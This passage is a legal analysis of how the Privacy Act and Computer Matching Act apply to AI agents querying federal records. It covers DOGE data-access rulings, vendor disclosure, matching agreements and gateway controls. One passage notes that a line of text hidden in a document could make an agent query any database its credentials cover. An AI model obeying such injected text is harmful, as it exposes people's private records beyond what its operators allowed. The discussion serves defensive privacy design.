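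Judge John Bates accepted that an executive order could create a need for access. But he noted that HHS had let one man into a contract-writing system on 29 January 2025 to look for waste and fraud, and the first order assigning DOGE such work came on 26 February. That order covered discretionary contracts and grants. In early March HHS nonetheless opened a repository of Medicare patients' diagnoses and clinical notes, which did not appear to hold that kind of spending data. It also opened its directory of new hires in the same period, whereas HUD had received only listed fields from that directory, under a written matching agreement.

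Modernization projects could still explain the access, but Bates had seen no evidence that DOGE staff were working on any at the two departments. He thought the most likely explanation was "that none of that happened". On 31 March, he denied both sides summary judgment on these claims because a jury could still believe the departments, and he gave both sides a chance to add evidence. He also ordered HHS to disclose how many agencies each DOGE affiliate had worked for at once. One affiliate had eight simultaneous appointments, and Bates doubted that anyone could faithfully serve so many agencies.

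Federal workers are also pursuing a proposed class action over their personal data. Judge Christopher Cooper found in March that they had adequately alleged a concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026). Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid* reports that he declined in August to reconsider.

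Judge Cote issued the clearest ruling that broad access is itself a disclosure, but it comes from one trial court and does not bind other courts. Plaintiffs lost elsewhere on questions of harm or procedure, so those losses are weak evidence against her reading.

### Whose need counts when software reads the record

Courts could ask who employed DOGE's staff and what their duties were. An AI agent, however, is neither an officer nor an employee, and it has no duties that could create a need for the records.

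The best argument for treating an agent as its user's tool is that the Act restricts disclosure to a person or another agency, and software is neither. When a caseworker looks someone up, the database program and the network handle the record, and nobody thinks the agency has disclosed it to either. On this view, what matters is whether the caseworker needs the record. An agent might also protect privacy, because it could check 100,000 people's wage records and show an official only the few dozen that look wrong.

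This argument gives agencies less freedom than it seems to, because if the agent is a tool, anyone who can instruct it can read whatever it can read. The agency would have to justify the agent's credentials by the needs of every such user. If the agent used the wage file to answer a clerk who had no right to see it, that would be a disclosure to her. In the OPM case, the government suggested that getting data through a career employee's permissions could not violate the Act. Cote called this "clearly wrong", and the same should apply to getting data through an agent's permissions.

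Many agents send the rows they retrieve to a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor is a "person" under the Act. If the vendor keeps those rows in logs that its engineers can read, that is enough for a disclosure on Cote's reading. The vendor is also unlikely to count as part of the agency. Bates cites a Supreme Court case on open-records law in which a consultant could count as an agency employee only if it represented no interest of its own or of another client. A vendor that studies its customers' data to improve its product has an interest of its own.

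The contractor rule may not close this gap, because it covers companies that operate a system of records. A vendor whose model only receives some rows and returns an answer might not be operating one, but a vendor that stored the exchanges and retrieved them by Social Security number for the agency probably would be. Either way, the agency would be wise to have a routine use that covers the vendor.

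The vendor's best reply is that it only rents out computing power. If its machines discard the rows after each answer and none of its staff can see them, that reply seems right under the "granting of access" half of OMB's definition. It is less certain under the other half, because the agency has still transferred the record. An agency can avoid the question by running the model on its own servers.

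### The health-claims file that nobody opens

The two arguments lead to different results for the wage-check agent's health-claims file. If the agent is a tool, the health agency disclosed the claims to the benefits agency's staff when it activated the credential, because the staff could then have told the agent to open the file. The need-to-know exception covers only employees of the agency that maintains the record, so the health agency would need a routine use or another exception. If a single department held both files, the need-to-know exception could apply, but the staff would have to show that they needed hospital records to check wages. If the agent completed the check without opening the file, that would be good evidence that they did not need them.

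What the vendor can see depends as much on where the credential is kept as on where the model runs. If the credential stays on the agency's computers and only query results go out, the vendor receives nothing from a file that the agent never opens. But if the vendor runs the whole agent and holds the credential, its staff may be able to read every claim.

One objection to treating access as disclosure is that it would make ordinary office systems unlawful. A caseworker can often look up any of 100,000 recipients but may open only fifty files in a month. If access is disclosure, and a possible future need does not justify it, the agency seems to have unlawfully disclosed the other 99,950 records.

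The answer is probably that the caseworker already has a duty to help whoever calls, and she cannot know in advance who that will be. The DOGE staff had no such task when they got access. The agent's use of the tax-address file looks more like the caseworker's, because some of the 100,000 people are bound to have mismatched surnames. But the agent has no comparable need for the health-claims file when it checks wages. Holding access in reserve is also harder to justify for software than for a person. If OPM could approve an urgent request in minutes, a computer could issue a narrow permission in seconds, much as with Zhu and Wang's short-lived certificates.

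Even if a higher court rejects Cote's view of disclosure, the health agency must still safeguard the file. A line of text hidden in a document could make the AI agent query any database its credentials cover. Security staff know about this risk, so it is fair to call it an anticipated threat. The simplest safeguard is to exclude the health-claims file from the agent's credentials.

It is less certain that a patient could enforce any of this. Bates and other judges in Washington treat unauthorized access to someone's private data as an injury in itself. Under the 2025 Fourth Circuit panel's view, she might have no case unless someone had searched for her specifically. An agent that searches everyone's records in the same way might never meet that condition, even if it opened her file.

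## When an agent's queries count as a matching program

Even when a disclosure is lawful, the Computer Matching Act requires agencies to have a written agreement before making it if the records are for use in a matching program. Whether the Act's duties apply to the wage-check agent therefore depends on the definition of "matching program," which Congress wrote in 1988, when agencies compared computer tapes.

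### The definition and its four elements

Section 552a(a)(8) of the *Privacy Act of 1974*, as amended, defines a matching program as "any computerized comparison" of certain records. In benefit cases, the comparison must involve two or more automated systems of records, or one such system and non-federal records. Its purpose must be to establish or verify eligibility for a federal benefit program, check continuing compliance with the program's rules, or recover payments and debts. The definition also covers comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records, for which it specifies no purpose.

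OMB's 1989 guidance divides the benefits part of the definition into four elements. Ortiz explains that a match must have all of them to be a matching program:

- a computerized comparison of records from two federal systems, or from a federal system and a state or local government's automated records
- covered people, meaning applicants, current and former recipients, and those who earn income by providing services under the program
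- a covered program, meaning a federal benefit program that gives individuals cash or in-kind assistance
- a covered purpose, meaning one of those in the statute

In OMB's example of a match that lacks only the last element, the Department of Education and the Department of Veterans Affairs compare their lists of student-loan and education-benefit recipients to keep addresses current. This is not a matching program, because updating an address does not decide anyone's eligibility. By the same reasoning, the wage-check agent could look up all 100,000 recipients in the tax-address file to correct mailing labels without triggering the Act. If it ran the same queries to find recipients who had moved out of the program's area, the Act could apply.

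### Whole files and single records

A House committee's 1988 report on the bill described two ways of matching. "Classic" matching compares all the records in one system with all the records in another. A single-record query looks up one person in another system, usually when that person applies for something. The older documents call such a query front-end verification.

Neither term appears in the statute, but the Senate committee's report noted that OMB's guidelines at the time left out single-record queries, and said the committee's bill would cover "checks on specific individuals to verify data." A bill from the previous Congress had defined front-end verification and regulated it by name, and the later bills dropped the term, which is some evidence that such checks were meant to be exempt. But the Senate report accompanied one of those later bills, so the committee probably did not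 intend the omission that way.

One example in OMB's 1989 guidance also appears to describe a single-record query. A state employee opens a federal system, enters an applicant's details from the state's computer file, compares them with the federal data and decides whether the applicant is eligible. OMB thought the Act would apply even if the applicant gave the details orally, because the state would probably keep a record of them.

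GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) nevertheless found that the seven agencies it asked disagreed about how to read the law. Officials at Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs thought it applied only when an agency compared two complete systems of records. The Social Security Administration had no matching agreement for Veterans Affairs staff's queries of its data, and its officials said it did not need one because those staff looked up the data directly at a terminal. One official added that the agreements they used instead were quicker to approve.

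The Department of Education, HHS and the Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service disagreed and treated single-record queries as covered. The Labor Department did not use such queries to establish eligibility. GAO also found that the Treasury had no matching agreements for Do Not Pay, a portal that agencies check before paying someone. Treasury officials believed a system that only answered queries did not need agreements, and planned to get them once they added batch matching.

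Social Security's argument would exempt the wage-check agent, because the agent's credentials give it direct access to the wage file. But the state employee in OMB's example also has direct access, and OMB counted that example as a matching program.

GAO recommended that OMB state whether the Act covers single-record queries. OMB declined in August 2017, saying that its guidance was clear and that agencies were responsible for following it. The Justice Department publishes the government's main overview of the Privacy Act but does not interpret the matching provisions there. It calls them "highly complex and specialized" and refers agencies to OMB.

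### The 2025 footnote on subsets

OMB partly answered the question in August 2025, in memorandum M-25-32, *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025). The memo mostly concerns a waiver of matching agreements for Do Not Pay. In its last footnote, OMB's director Russell Vought wrote that the matching rules cover a subset of a system of records if the subset "itself would meet the definition of system of records".

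The wage records of 100,000 recipients are a group of records that the agency retrieves by Social Security number, so they meet that definition. The footnote therefore conflicts with the view that only complete systems count, and an agency can no longer plausibly avoid the Act by leaving part of a file out of a batch.

The footnote does much less to settle whether single-record queries count. One record is not a group in ordinary English, so an agency could accept the footnote and still treat a lookup of one person as exempt. The footnote doesn't explain how to count when software makes 100,000 lookups in a row. All the records retrieved might form one subset, or each lookup might count separately as a retrieval of one record. The memo also notes that Do Not Pay activity outside a matching program needs no waiver, but gives no example of such activity.

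### Whether the wage-check agent runs a matching program

Suppose the benefit is federally funded, another federal agency holds the wage file, and the agent looks up recipients one at a time. The argument that this is a matching program has five premises:

1. Looking up a recipient's wages and checking them against her declared income is a computerized comparison.
2. Comparing records from two systems of records counts as comparing the systems.
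3. The 100,000 lookups belong to a single comparison, because one task produced them all.
4. The people, the program and the purpose are all covered.
5. No exception applies.

The wage-check agent retrieves wage records and compares them with the income the recipient declared. If it only retrieved the records and a caseworker compared them, there would be a stronger argument that its queries fall outside the Act, which leaves out manual comparisons. *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-90* (Kulick, 1989) offers some support for distinguishing retrieval from comparison. In it, Donald Kulick, a Labor Department official, told state offices that federal agencies could supply wage details for a former federal worker's unemployment claim without triggering the Act. The state used those details to decide the claim, and Kulick did not consider that a "computerized comparison".

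The statute's wording allows an objection to the premise about systems, but the objection is probably wrong. Congress referred to a comparison of "two or more automated systems of records", which could mean whole systems, whereas the agent compares one woman's wage record with her benefit record. This is the best textual argument for the view that Homeland Security gave GAO. But the Act exempts certain matches by criminal investigators seeking evidence against "a named person or persons", and investigators would hardly need an exemption for looking up one suspect if the Act covered only comparisons of whole systems. OMB's 2025 memo also describes a matching program as a comparison of records from two or more systems.

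Even if a single-record query is exempt, exempting 100,000 of them would let any agency avoid the Act with a few lines of code that repeat a query for each name on a list. The argument for exempting them all is that the Act sets no number at which exempt queries become a matching program. But in 1989 OMB said it was "extremely concerned" that agencies not adopt practices that deliberately avoid the Act. Vought also defined a matching program to include the investigation and any action that follow the match, so it is more than a single search.

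Adding lookups together raises a difficulty, because caseworkers might also make 100,000 lookups over a year, each prompted by someone's application. If those lookups are treated as separate but the agent's are not, the reason must be that one instruction covers everyone on the agent's list. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, although OMB has not adopted it. On the Senate committee's view, each lookup is covered anyway, so no line is needed.

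The premise about people, program and purpose depends mostly on facts. The Act does not protect recipients who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A benefit that a state runs and funds entirely by itself is not a federal benefit program. A search for unreported wages is plainly a check on compliance with the program's rules, even if an agency describes it as improving data quality.

Who holds the wage file can matter more than any of this. Kulick noted that states hold the wage records for unemployment insurance, so those records are not a federal system of records. The Act does not apply when a state's agent compares that state's benefit rolls with that state's wage file, but it does apply if the agent uses a federal wage file.

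On the facts assumed here, the first four premises seem sound. The agency would need an exception to avoid the Act.

### Matches nobody asked for

Suppose staff tell the agent only to correct recipients' addresses, but it also opens the wage file and reports that forty people seem to have undeclared jobs. Correcting addresses is not a purpose the law covers, and the law does not treat software as having purposes of its own. The agency could therefore argue that no matching program took place and that it is free to investigate the forty people.

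This argument is weak if the agency uses the list. When staff use the result to check someone's eligibility, the comparison has a covered purpose, and Vought's definition includes that follow-up. The agency cannot fix the problem by signing an agreement afterwards, because the Act requires the agreement before the disclosure. It would do better to discard the list and, if it wants the wage check, get an agreement and then run the check again.

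The agent might also compare the files without writing a query that joins them. It could retrieve a woman's declared income in one step and her wages in another, then compare the two figures in its working text. This should still count as a computerized comparison, because the definition does not require the database to do the comparing. Proving that a comparison happened is harder. A query log would record that the agent received both figures but not whether it compared them, so the cautious approach is to assume that it did.

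### Statistics, commercial data and investigations

The Act exempts matches that produce aggregate statistics without personal identifiers. It separately exempts matches for research or statistical projects, but only if nobody may use the specific data to make decisions about particular people. If the wage-check agent counts how many recipients have unreported wages, the agency can use the first exemption. If the agent also saves the names and a caseworker uses them to cut someone's benefits, neither exemption should apply.

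The result is less clear if the agent keeps no names. Suppose it reports that a third of recipients who work as cleaners have undeclared wages, and the agency then decides to investigate every cleaner. The match led to these investigations, but the agency used only an aggregate figure. The research exception bans using the data against individuals, but the exception for aggregate statistics does not, so the first match is probably exempt. The agency would still need an agreement if it then ran the cleaners' names against the wage file.

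A larger gap, which GAO notes, is that the Act's definitions exclude matches between federal records and commercial data. OMB's guidance limits "non-federal records" to records held by state and local governments or their agents, so the term doesn't cover a data broker's files. An agency could therefore avoid the matching rules by buying payroll data and having its AI agent search that instead of the federal wage file, even if the commercial data were less accurate. The Privacy Act's ordinary disclosure rule would still apply if the AI agent sent recipients' Social Security numbers to the broker.

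The exception for criminal investigations covers only matches run by an agency or office whose principal function is criminal law enforcement. That agency or office must already have opened a specific investigation of a named person or persons, and the match must be meant to gather evidence against them. A benefits office does not qualify, even if it suspects fraud. Investigators also cannot use the exception to have an agent search 100,000 records for people to investigate. Once they have opened a case against one recipient, they could have an agent look up her wages without a matching agreement.

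Congress has given much more latitude to inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within. In 2010 it exempted fraud, waste and abuse matches by the HHS secretary and inspector general, as the current text from the Justice Department shows. That exemption might also cover matches HHS runs on the TANF records for its "program integrity reviews", whatever the courts decide about the routine use.

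The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 extended an exemption from the matching rules to every inspector general's audits, investigations and other reviews, and to matches that an agency performs in coordination with an inspector general. The rules would not apply if an inspector general ran the wage-check agent as part of an audit. A benefits agency might also avoid them by running the agent jointly with an inspector general, although a court could ask whether the inspector general had any real part in the project. The exemption would not change the agent's queries or the risk of error for recipients.

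### Merging the databases first

The Act also exempts a match if an agency uses only records from its own systems of records, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel, a group that includes retirees. An agency therefore needs a matching agreement to search its own files for reasons to discipline its employees, but not to search them for reasons to cut someone's benefits.

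The exception matters most in large departments. HHS holds TANF reports, the directory of new hires and Medicare records. If the department counts as one agency, its staff could let an AI agent search all three without a matching agreement. HUD, which is a separate department, needed a matching agreement for the new-hire directory.

The benefits agency could try to create the same situation by copying the wage file into its own system and letting the agent search it there. The agency holding the file would need a routine use or another exception to share it. The benefits agency would have to publish a notice for its new system and could keep only information that is "relevant and necessary" to its work. But if the later search is an exempt internal match, the agencies could argue that they did not transfer the file for a matching program and so never needed a matching agreement.

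An agency could make the even more aggressive argument that it maintains any file its agent queries, without copying it, because the Privacy Act defines "maintain" to include "use". A court would probably reject this, since every match would then be internal and the Act would regulate almost nothing.

The best answer to the copying plan is that the agencies must judge the transfer by its purpose at the time they make it. If the benefits agency wanted the wage file to compare it with its rolls, it received the records for use in a matching program, and how long it stores them first should not change that. OMB's warnings against deliberate avoidance support this answer.

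They are less help when nobody meant to avoid the Act. Suppose a department combined its databases five years ago to replace old software, and today gives an agent access to the combined database. The internal-match exception probably applies, and it would be hard to show that the department merged the files to escape the Act. This may be the hardest to challenge of all the ways to run the wage check without a matching agreement. Agents also give agencies another reason to merge their data.

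### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, EPIC and five individuals sued Homeland Security, the Social Security Administration and the Justice Department on 30 September 2025, alleging that the agencies were consolidating Americans' records, partly by expanding SAVE. They also relied on the 1988 Act. EPIC says the overhauled SAVE is a new matching program that Homeland Security runs without having signed matching agreements or published notice of them.

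The expanded SAVE system clearly compares records by computer. As the U.S. Supreme Court describes it, a state or local agency uploads a person's name, date of birth, or full or partial Social Security number. SAVE automatically passes this information to the Social Security Administration, which searches its databases and returns the person's details and citizenship status to Homeland Security. SAVE then confirms to the agency that the person is a citizen or asks for more information. If SAVE still cannot confirm citizenship, the agency must ask the person for proof.

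In 2014 Homeland Security told GAO that the Act did not cover SAVE because SAVE did not compare two complete systems of records. That argument is weaker now because several states have run their entire voter lists through SAVE (Joffe-Block 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*).

But the plaintiffs' matching claim has a different weakness, the purpose of the check. Voter registration is not cash or in-kind assistance, so a voter check is not a matching program under OMB's four elements. The claim is stronger where agencies use SAVE to decide on benefits. If this reading is right, a state can compare millions of voters with Social Security's records without triggering the Act, but in the Senate committee's view an agency needs a matching agreement to check even one applicant for food aid. This matters to voters because SAVE has wrongly flagged some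 citizens born abroad, and the Act's verification rules protect people only in matching programs.

The courts have not yet resolved this. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused the plaintiffs' first request to halt the changes in a November 2025 order, then ruled for them in June 2026. *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026) quotes her finding that the agencies "knew that the database violates those statutory protections".

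On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit refused the government's request to suspend the ruling. The court explained in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that the government had raised its main arguments about a separate statute, the Social Security Act, only after losing. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented. He thought the case's "quite unusual circumstances" helped excuse the delay, according to Law & Crime.

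The Supreme Court sided with the government three weeks later, but its order relied on the 1996 immigration law, not on the definition of a matching program. Its summary of the Privacy Act claim covered the rules on disclosure and on notice and comment but did not list matching agreements separately. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that tens of millions of voter records had gone through SAVE before Sooknanan blocked it. The Supreme Court's order lets Homeland Security run the expanded system again while the D.C. Circuit considers the appeal, which it has agreed to expedite.

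## Turning a matching agreement into rules a machine can check

The U.S. Code lists eleven things, lettered (A) to (K), that a matching agreement must specify. Several, such as the data fields and the end date, could become settings in the software between an AI agent and a database. Others require judgments that people must make, though the software can record them.

The agencies must send a copy of the agreement to two committees of Congress and give one to anyone who asks. The agreement takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the committees' copies are sent and lasts for up to 18 months. In its last three months, the data integrity board may renew it for up to a year without further review if the program will continue "without any change" and both agencies certify in writing that they have kept to the terms. According to the IRS's manual, agencies cannot renew an agreement twice. They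 must re-establish the program with a new cost-benefit analysis and board approval, so it can run for at most 30 months between full reviews.

### Fields, counts and dates

The Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreement* with the IRS is a simple example. The department needs current addresses for the people it sues over debts to the government. Each week it sends the IRS a file of debtors, and the IRS looks them up in its taxpayer file.

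Clause (C) requires the agreement to describe the records, including each data element, the approximate number of records, and the starting and completion dates. The department submits each debtor's Social Security number and the first four letters of the surname. The IRS returns the latest address only if both match its file. Otherwise it returns a no-match code.

An agent could work under the same terms through a gateway, a program that checks each request before the database runs it. The gateway would need a list of permitted columns and a list of permitted people. Without the second list, the agent could fetch anyone's address, although the agreement covers only debtors whose cases have reached the department. Neither list limits what a permitted field reveals. For example, an address can show that someone lives in a prison or a women's shelter.

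The record count could become a query budget. The agreement puts the volume at about 2,500 records a year, while the cost-benefit analysis attached to it uses 2,600. Officials can tolerate the difference, but a gateway needs one number and a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. The gateway also has to count people rather than queries, since a single SQL query can return one row or 100,000. A budget of 2,500 people would stop an agent from copying the whole taxpayer file, but it would not protect 2,500 people whom an official had picked for a bad reason.

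Dates are the easiest terms to turn into rules, because the agent's credentials can expire when the agreement does. Someone must first settle the start date, since one clause gives 1 January 2025 and the last page gives 30 January. Expiry stops new queries but does not delete copies already made. Access may also have to end before the expiry date. The statute bars a source agency from disclosing more records once it has reason to believe that the recipient is breaking the agreement, and the IRS reserved the right to suspend exchanges immediately. The source agency therefore needs to be able to revoke the agent's credentials at any time.

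### Results, copies and deletion

Clause (H) bans copying or passing on the source agency's records unless a law requires it or the match depends on it. The closest control is a limit on the agent's outputs. The agency could let the agent write results to only one case system, give it no tool for emailing or uploading them, and use a filter to block any text that contains an address. But the filter would miss a paraphrase, such as a note that a debtor has moved back in with her mother, which still reveals where she lives.

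The Justice Department's agreement also contains an exception that lets the agencies disclose results for a civil or criminal investigation "if the match uncovers activity that warrants such action". No filter could apply this exception, because an official has to decide whether the activity warrants an investigation.

Clause (F) covers the deletion of identifiable records that the recipient creates during the match, and clause (I) covers the use, return or destruction of the records it received. The IRS erases each weekly request file after about 30 days. The department destroys the matching file once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has ended.

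An agent leaves copies in more places than a tape match did. Besides the results file, copies may remain in its working text, temporary tables, notes it saves for later tasks, and the vendor's logs and backups. A deletion program can clear all of these, but only if someone has listed them. If the vendor has already trained a newer model on the transcripts, deleting them will not remove what that model learned.

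Deletion also conflicts with record-keeping. The department has to log everything it produces from the tax data and everyone who receives it. If an agent's log stores the rows themselves, the log becomes another copy to protect. The log could instead store only which records the agent read and when, but then an auditor might be unable to tell what the agent saw, because the source file may have changed since.

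Clause (G), on security, has the most obvious technical counterparts, such as encryption and access controls. Under one of the IRS's terms, the department should not mix tax data with other records unless it protects the whole file to the tax standard and labels the tax data within it. This would be awkward for an agent, which mixes records whenever it reads two files. Its entire working text would need that protection once an address entered it. Software can keep labels attached to data as the agent combines it, but it cannot stop an employee from repeating what she reads on the screen.

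### Clauses that need judgment

Clause (A) requires the agreement to state the match's purpose and legal authority. The nearest control for purpose is a code that each request must carry. The gateway can compare the code with a list, but the code is only a declaration by whoever set the task. Legal authority is no easier to check. The address match relies on a tax provision that lets agencies obtain a taxpayer's address to collect or settle a federal claim. A computer can confirm that a request cites this provision, but a lawyer has to decide whether a disputed debt is such a claim.

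Clause (B) requires a justification and the anticipated results, including a specific estimate of any savings. Software can do the arithmetic, but the address match shows that correct arithmetic does little to make an estimate reliable. The department made 2,580 address requests in fiscal year 2023 and recovered about $3.2 million from the related cases. It divided that sum by the $39,106 that the IRS billed it in 2024 to get the ratio of $82 to $1 reported in the Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025*. The ratio for the same match was $202 to $1 in the Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2024*.

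The calculation counts all the money recovered in those cases as a benefit of the match, including money the department would have collected anyway. It also leaves out the department's staff costs. The match costs so little that it may well be worthwhile, but a rule such as "stop if the ratio falls below 100" would have stopped it for no good reason.

Clause (J) requires information on any assessments of the records' accuracy. A program can reject a malformed number or an out-of-date record. But the department described the probability of incorrect information in its own debtor data as "small to none" and gave no error rate, so software has no threshold to apply.

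The remaining clauses, (D), (E) and (K), mix the two kinds of check. Clause (D) requires procedures for telling applicants and recipients that agencies may match their information. A gateway could exclude anyone without a recorded notice, but it could not check whether the person understood the notice. The department thought this clause did not apply because the match only supplies addresses and neither agency decides on benefits.

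Clause (E) covers verification. A case system can block a benefit cut until an official records a check, but the record does not prove that the official looked at anything. In the address match, the department argued that it could verify an address only by reaching the debtor there. Clause (K) gives the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, access to the recipient's records. That could become a read-only account for auditors, but its usefulness would depend on the agency's logs.

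Agencies can now skip the full list for some matches. As the Treasury Department (2025) announced, the Treasury secretary authorized a four-year waiver for Do Not Pay matches that meet OMB's criteria. Vought requires a data sharing agreement in place of the matching agreement, with at least five terms:

- the categories of records, including each data element
- procedures for verifying results
- security procedures
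- limits on copying and redisclosure
- rules on use, and on return or destruction

This list retains much of what a machine could check but omits the justification, the savings estimate and the accuracy assessments. It also omits purpose and legal authority, but the waiver covers only improper payments, and agencies must still publish a notice of each program. The omission of the record count and the dates is harder to defend, since they are among the easiest terms to enforce.

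HHS is already relying on the waiver, which runs until 10 September 2029. *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice*, from the counties' association NACo, reports that the Treasury is relying on it too, in a May 2026 notice that covers about 40 of its programs. The waiver covers only checks made through Do Not Pay, so the wage-check agent would not qualify if it queried another agency's wage file directly.

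### A policy for the wage check

The table below shows an agreement for the wage-check example written as a policy. In this version, one federal agency holds the wage file and another holds the tax-address file. All the figures are invented.

| Clause | Rule | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A: purpose and authority | Decide whether a recipient earned more in a given month than she declared. Cite the statute that permits the check. | Officials; the gateway confirms only that both entries exist |
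| B: justification | Review the program if officials confirm fewer than half of the flagged cases in a quarter. | Officials, using counts from the case system |
| C: people | Current recipients only. | Gateway |
| C: fields | Wage file: Social Security number, surname, month, gross wages. Tax-address file: Social Security number, names and address, but only if the surname in the wage file differs from the one on the benefit rolls. Health-claims file: nothing. | Gateway |
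| C: numbers | Up to 100,000 people a month in the wage file and 3,000 in the tax-address file. | Gateway |
| C: dates | 1 January 2027 to 30 June 2028. | Credentials that expire |
| D: notice | Skip anyone whose file has no matching notice. | Gateway |
| E: verification | Cut no benefit until an official confirms the wages and the recipient has had a chance to respond. | Case system and an official |
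| F and I: deletion | Delete working text, saved notes and temporary tables once the result is in the case system. | Deletion program |
| G: security | Run the model on the agency's own servers. Protect the working text as tax data once it holds an address. | Security staff |
| H: outputs | Write the declared and recorded wages to the case system. Send nothing elsewhere, and never write out an address. | Gateway |
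| J: accuracy | Measure errors in the wage file every quarter. | Officials |
| K: audit | Let GAO read the query log. | Read-only account |

This would probably take two agreements, because the wage file and the tax-address file belong to different agencies. The IRS's manual requires a separate agreement with each agency for which the IRS runs a match. OMB's *Protecting Privacy while Reducing Improper Payments with the Do Not Pay Initiative* (2013) allowed a single agreement to cover several agencies, but it did so under a special statute and only for Do Not Pay. If the two agreements differed, the gateway would have to apply the stricter term.

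Now suppose that the agent sends the gateway three queries in April 2027.

```
1. SELECT ssn, surname, gross_wages FROM wages
   WHERE month = '2027-03' AND ssn IN (current recipients)

2. SELECT admitted, discharged FROM health_claims
   WHERE ssn = (one recipient)

3. SELECT ssn, surname, gross_wages FROM wages
   WHERE month = '2027-03' AND ssn = (another recipient)
```

The gateway runs the first query, the wage check. It refuses the second, in which the agent tries to find out whether a woman with wages in March was really ill that month, because no column of the health-claims file is on the list. Government policy supports leaving that file out. Vought notes in his memo that the executive order behind the waiver treats health records as unnecessary for detecting improper payments.

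The third query also runs, because it uses permitted columns, concerns a current recipient and stays within the budget. But the recipient is the ex-husband of a supervisor, who told the agent to check him because she wants to know what he earns before a child-support hearing. The agent writes his wages to the case system, where she reads them.

A list of permitted columns could not have caught this query, because it retrieves one row of what the first query retrieves lawfully. A better output rule would help. If the agent recorded wages only when they exceeded the declared amount, the supervisor would learn nothing about her former husband if he had declared his income honestly. The agency could also have the agent check the whole list each month and prevent staff from selecting individual names. If he did have undeclared wages, though, she would still see them unless the case system blocked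 her from his file, which would require someone to know that they had been married.

### An agent that chooses its next step

The main objection to these rules is that they waste an agent's ability to follow up on things nobody expected, which is what makes it useful, because a matching agreement describes the comparison before it starts. This is the generality problem again, with lists of fields in place of purposes.

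An agreement can define a class of queries without fixing each one. Clause (C) requires a description of the records but not the text or order of the queries, so the agent can choose both. The tax-address rule in the table also makes access depend on an earlier result, and the gateway can test that condition itself by comparing the two surnames. In the real address match, the IRS similarly releases an address only after the number and the name both match.

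This reply works for familiar kinds of surprises, such as mismatched surnames, duplicate numbers, or wages an employer reported in the wrong month. Officials can write rules for these in advance without knowing whose records will need them.

It works less well when the agent finds something of a kind no one anticipated. Suppose 200 recipients appear in the wage file with exactly the same pay. They might work for one employer on a fixed wage, or someone might be using their numbers to invent employees. A register of employers could settle the question, but the agreement doesn't include one. The agent has to stop, and officials have to decide whether to ask for a change, which would take a while. OMB's October 2016 draft of Circular A-108, which covers Privacy Act reporting, illustrated the standard process for a new or modified matching program with a timetable of about 60 days, half for review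 by OMB and Congress and half for public comment.

A two-month wait gives agencies a strong reason to ask for everything at the start. For example, one IRS notice describes a match to catch employees and contractors who send unencrypted messages in breach of security policy. The IRS will use "any or all of the data elements" in the listed systems "to the extent necessary", and those elements include spouses' names and taxpayers' return information. A gateway with that wording as its policy would not refuse any request for data in those systems. The agreement itself may be more precise, since a public notice is only a summary.

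The statute's wording counts against such a list. It requires a matching agreement to describe "each data element that will be used", and an entry can meet that requirement by naming a field with a stated condition, but not by naming a whole database. In its 2013 guidance, OMB likewise told paying agencies to match only against sources that are relevant and necessary for the specific purpose.

Even a well-drawn class leaves a gap, because the gateway checks each query separately. An agent that looked up one woman's surname and address every month could work out when she separated from her husband, even though each lookup was within the rules. A limit on lookups per person would reduce this risk, but the monthly totals in the table would not.

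An agreement can give an agent considerable freedom within files that officials have already considered, and very little beyond them. That limit seems right, because whether to open another agency's records about 200 people is the kind of decision Congress gave to the agencies and their boards. An agent that stops to ask has still done useful work by finding the pattern. The 60-day wait is a separate problem, which agencies could shorten in practice by including likely follow-ups, with conditions, in the first agreement.

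### Changing the model, the tools or the data

An agreement can last 30 months if renewed, but few agencies will want to run the same AI model for that long. Whether they need permission to replace it depends on what counts as a significant change. The statute requires agencies to notify OMB and Congress before making one. Under the IRS's manual, a significant modification also needs board approval, a cost-benefit analysis and public notice at least 30 days ahead. The modified agreement can then run for 18 months.

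OMB's draft circular gives five examples of significant changes to a matching program:

- a change to its purpose
- a change in the agency's authority to conduct it
- more types of records, or a significant increase in the number of records
- more categories of people
- a different source or recipient agency

Changes not on the list also count if they are substantive enough to warrant a new notice. OMB (2016) reissued the circular that December.

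Adding a new data source, such as the register of employers, is the easy case because it would bring in a new type of record and probably a new source agency. Agencies modify programs partway through an agreement. For example, a notice in the Federal Register (2024) announced changes to an IRS program that supplies tax information to other agencies. The changes were to take effect in July 2024, although the existing agreements ran until December.

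The effect of a new tool on the agreement depends on what the tool can reach. A calculator changes nothing, but a tool that opens another database adds a new data source. If the agent types a recipient's name and employer into a web search tool, the search company receives both, which would breach the redisclosure ban whether or not adding the tool counts as a significant change.

None of the five examples mentions software, so a new model version probably does not count as a significant modification if the gateway enforces the same policy, since the agent still compares the same fields for the same people. But the new model might behave differently within those limits. If it looked up 3,000 addresses a month where the old one looked up 300, that could be a significant increase in records, even though the table allows it. If it flagged three times as many recipients, the savings estimate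 and verification staffing would both be out of date. An agency could check beforehand by running both models on the same past month and comparing whom they flag. A large difference would be a good reason to treat the new version as a significant modification.

Moving the model from the agency's servers to a vendor's is more likely to count. OMB's draft includes a move to cloud storage among its examples of technology changes that agencies report for systems of records. Moving the model to a vendor's servers would also break the security rule in the table and could make the vendor a recipient of the data.

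The formal test for renewal is stricter, because the program must continue without any change. In practice, agencies allow themselves minor changes. The Department of Justice's *Renewal Computer Matching Agreement* extends the address match to 29 July 2027, and both agencies certify that the program will continue unchanged. The same document replaces the list of people to contact, a change labeled "non-substantive". Replacing an agent's model would be harder to describe that way, because the model determines which records the agent opens next.

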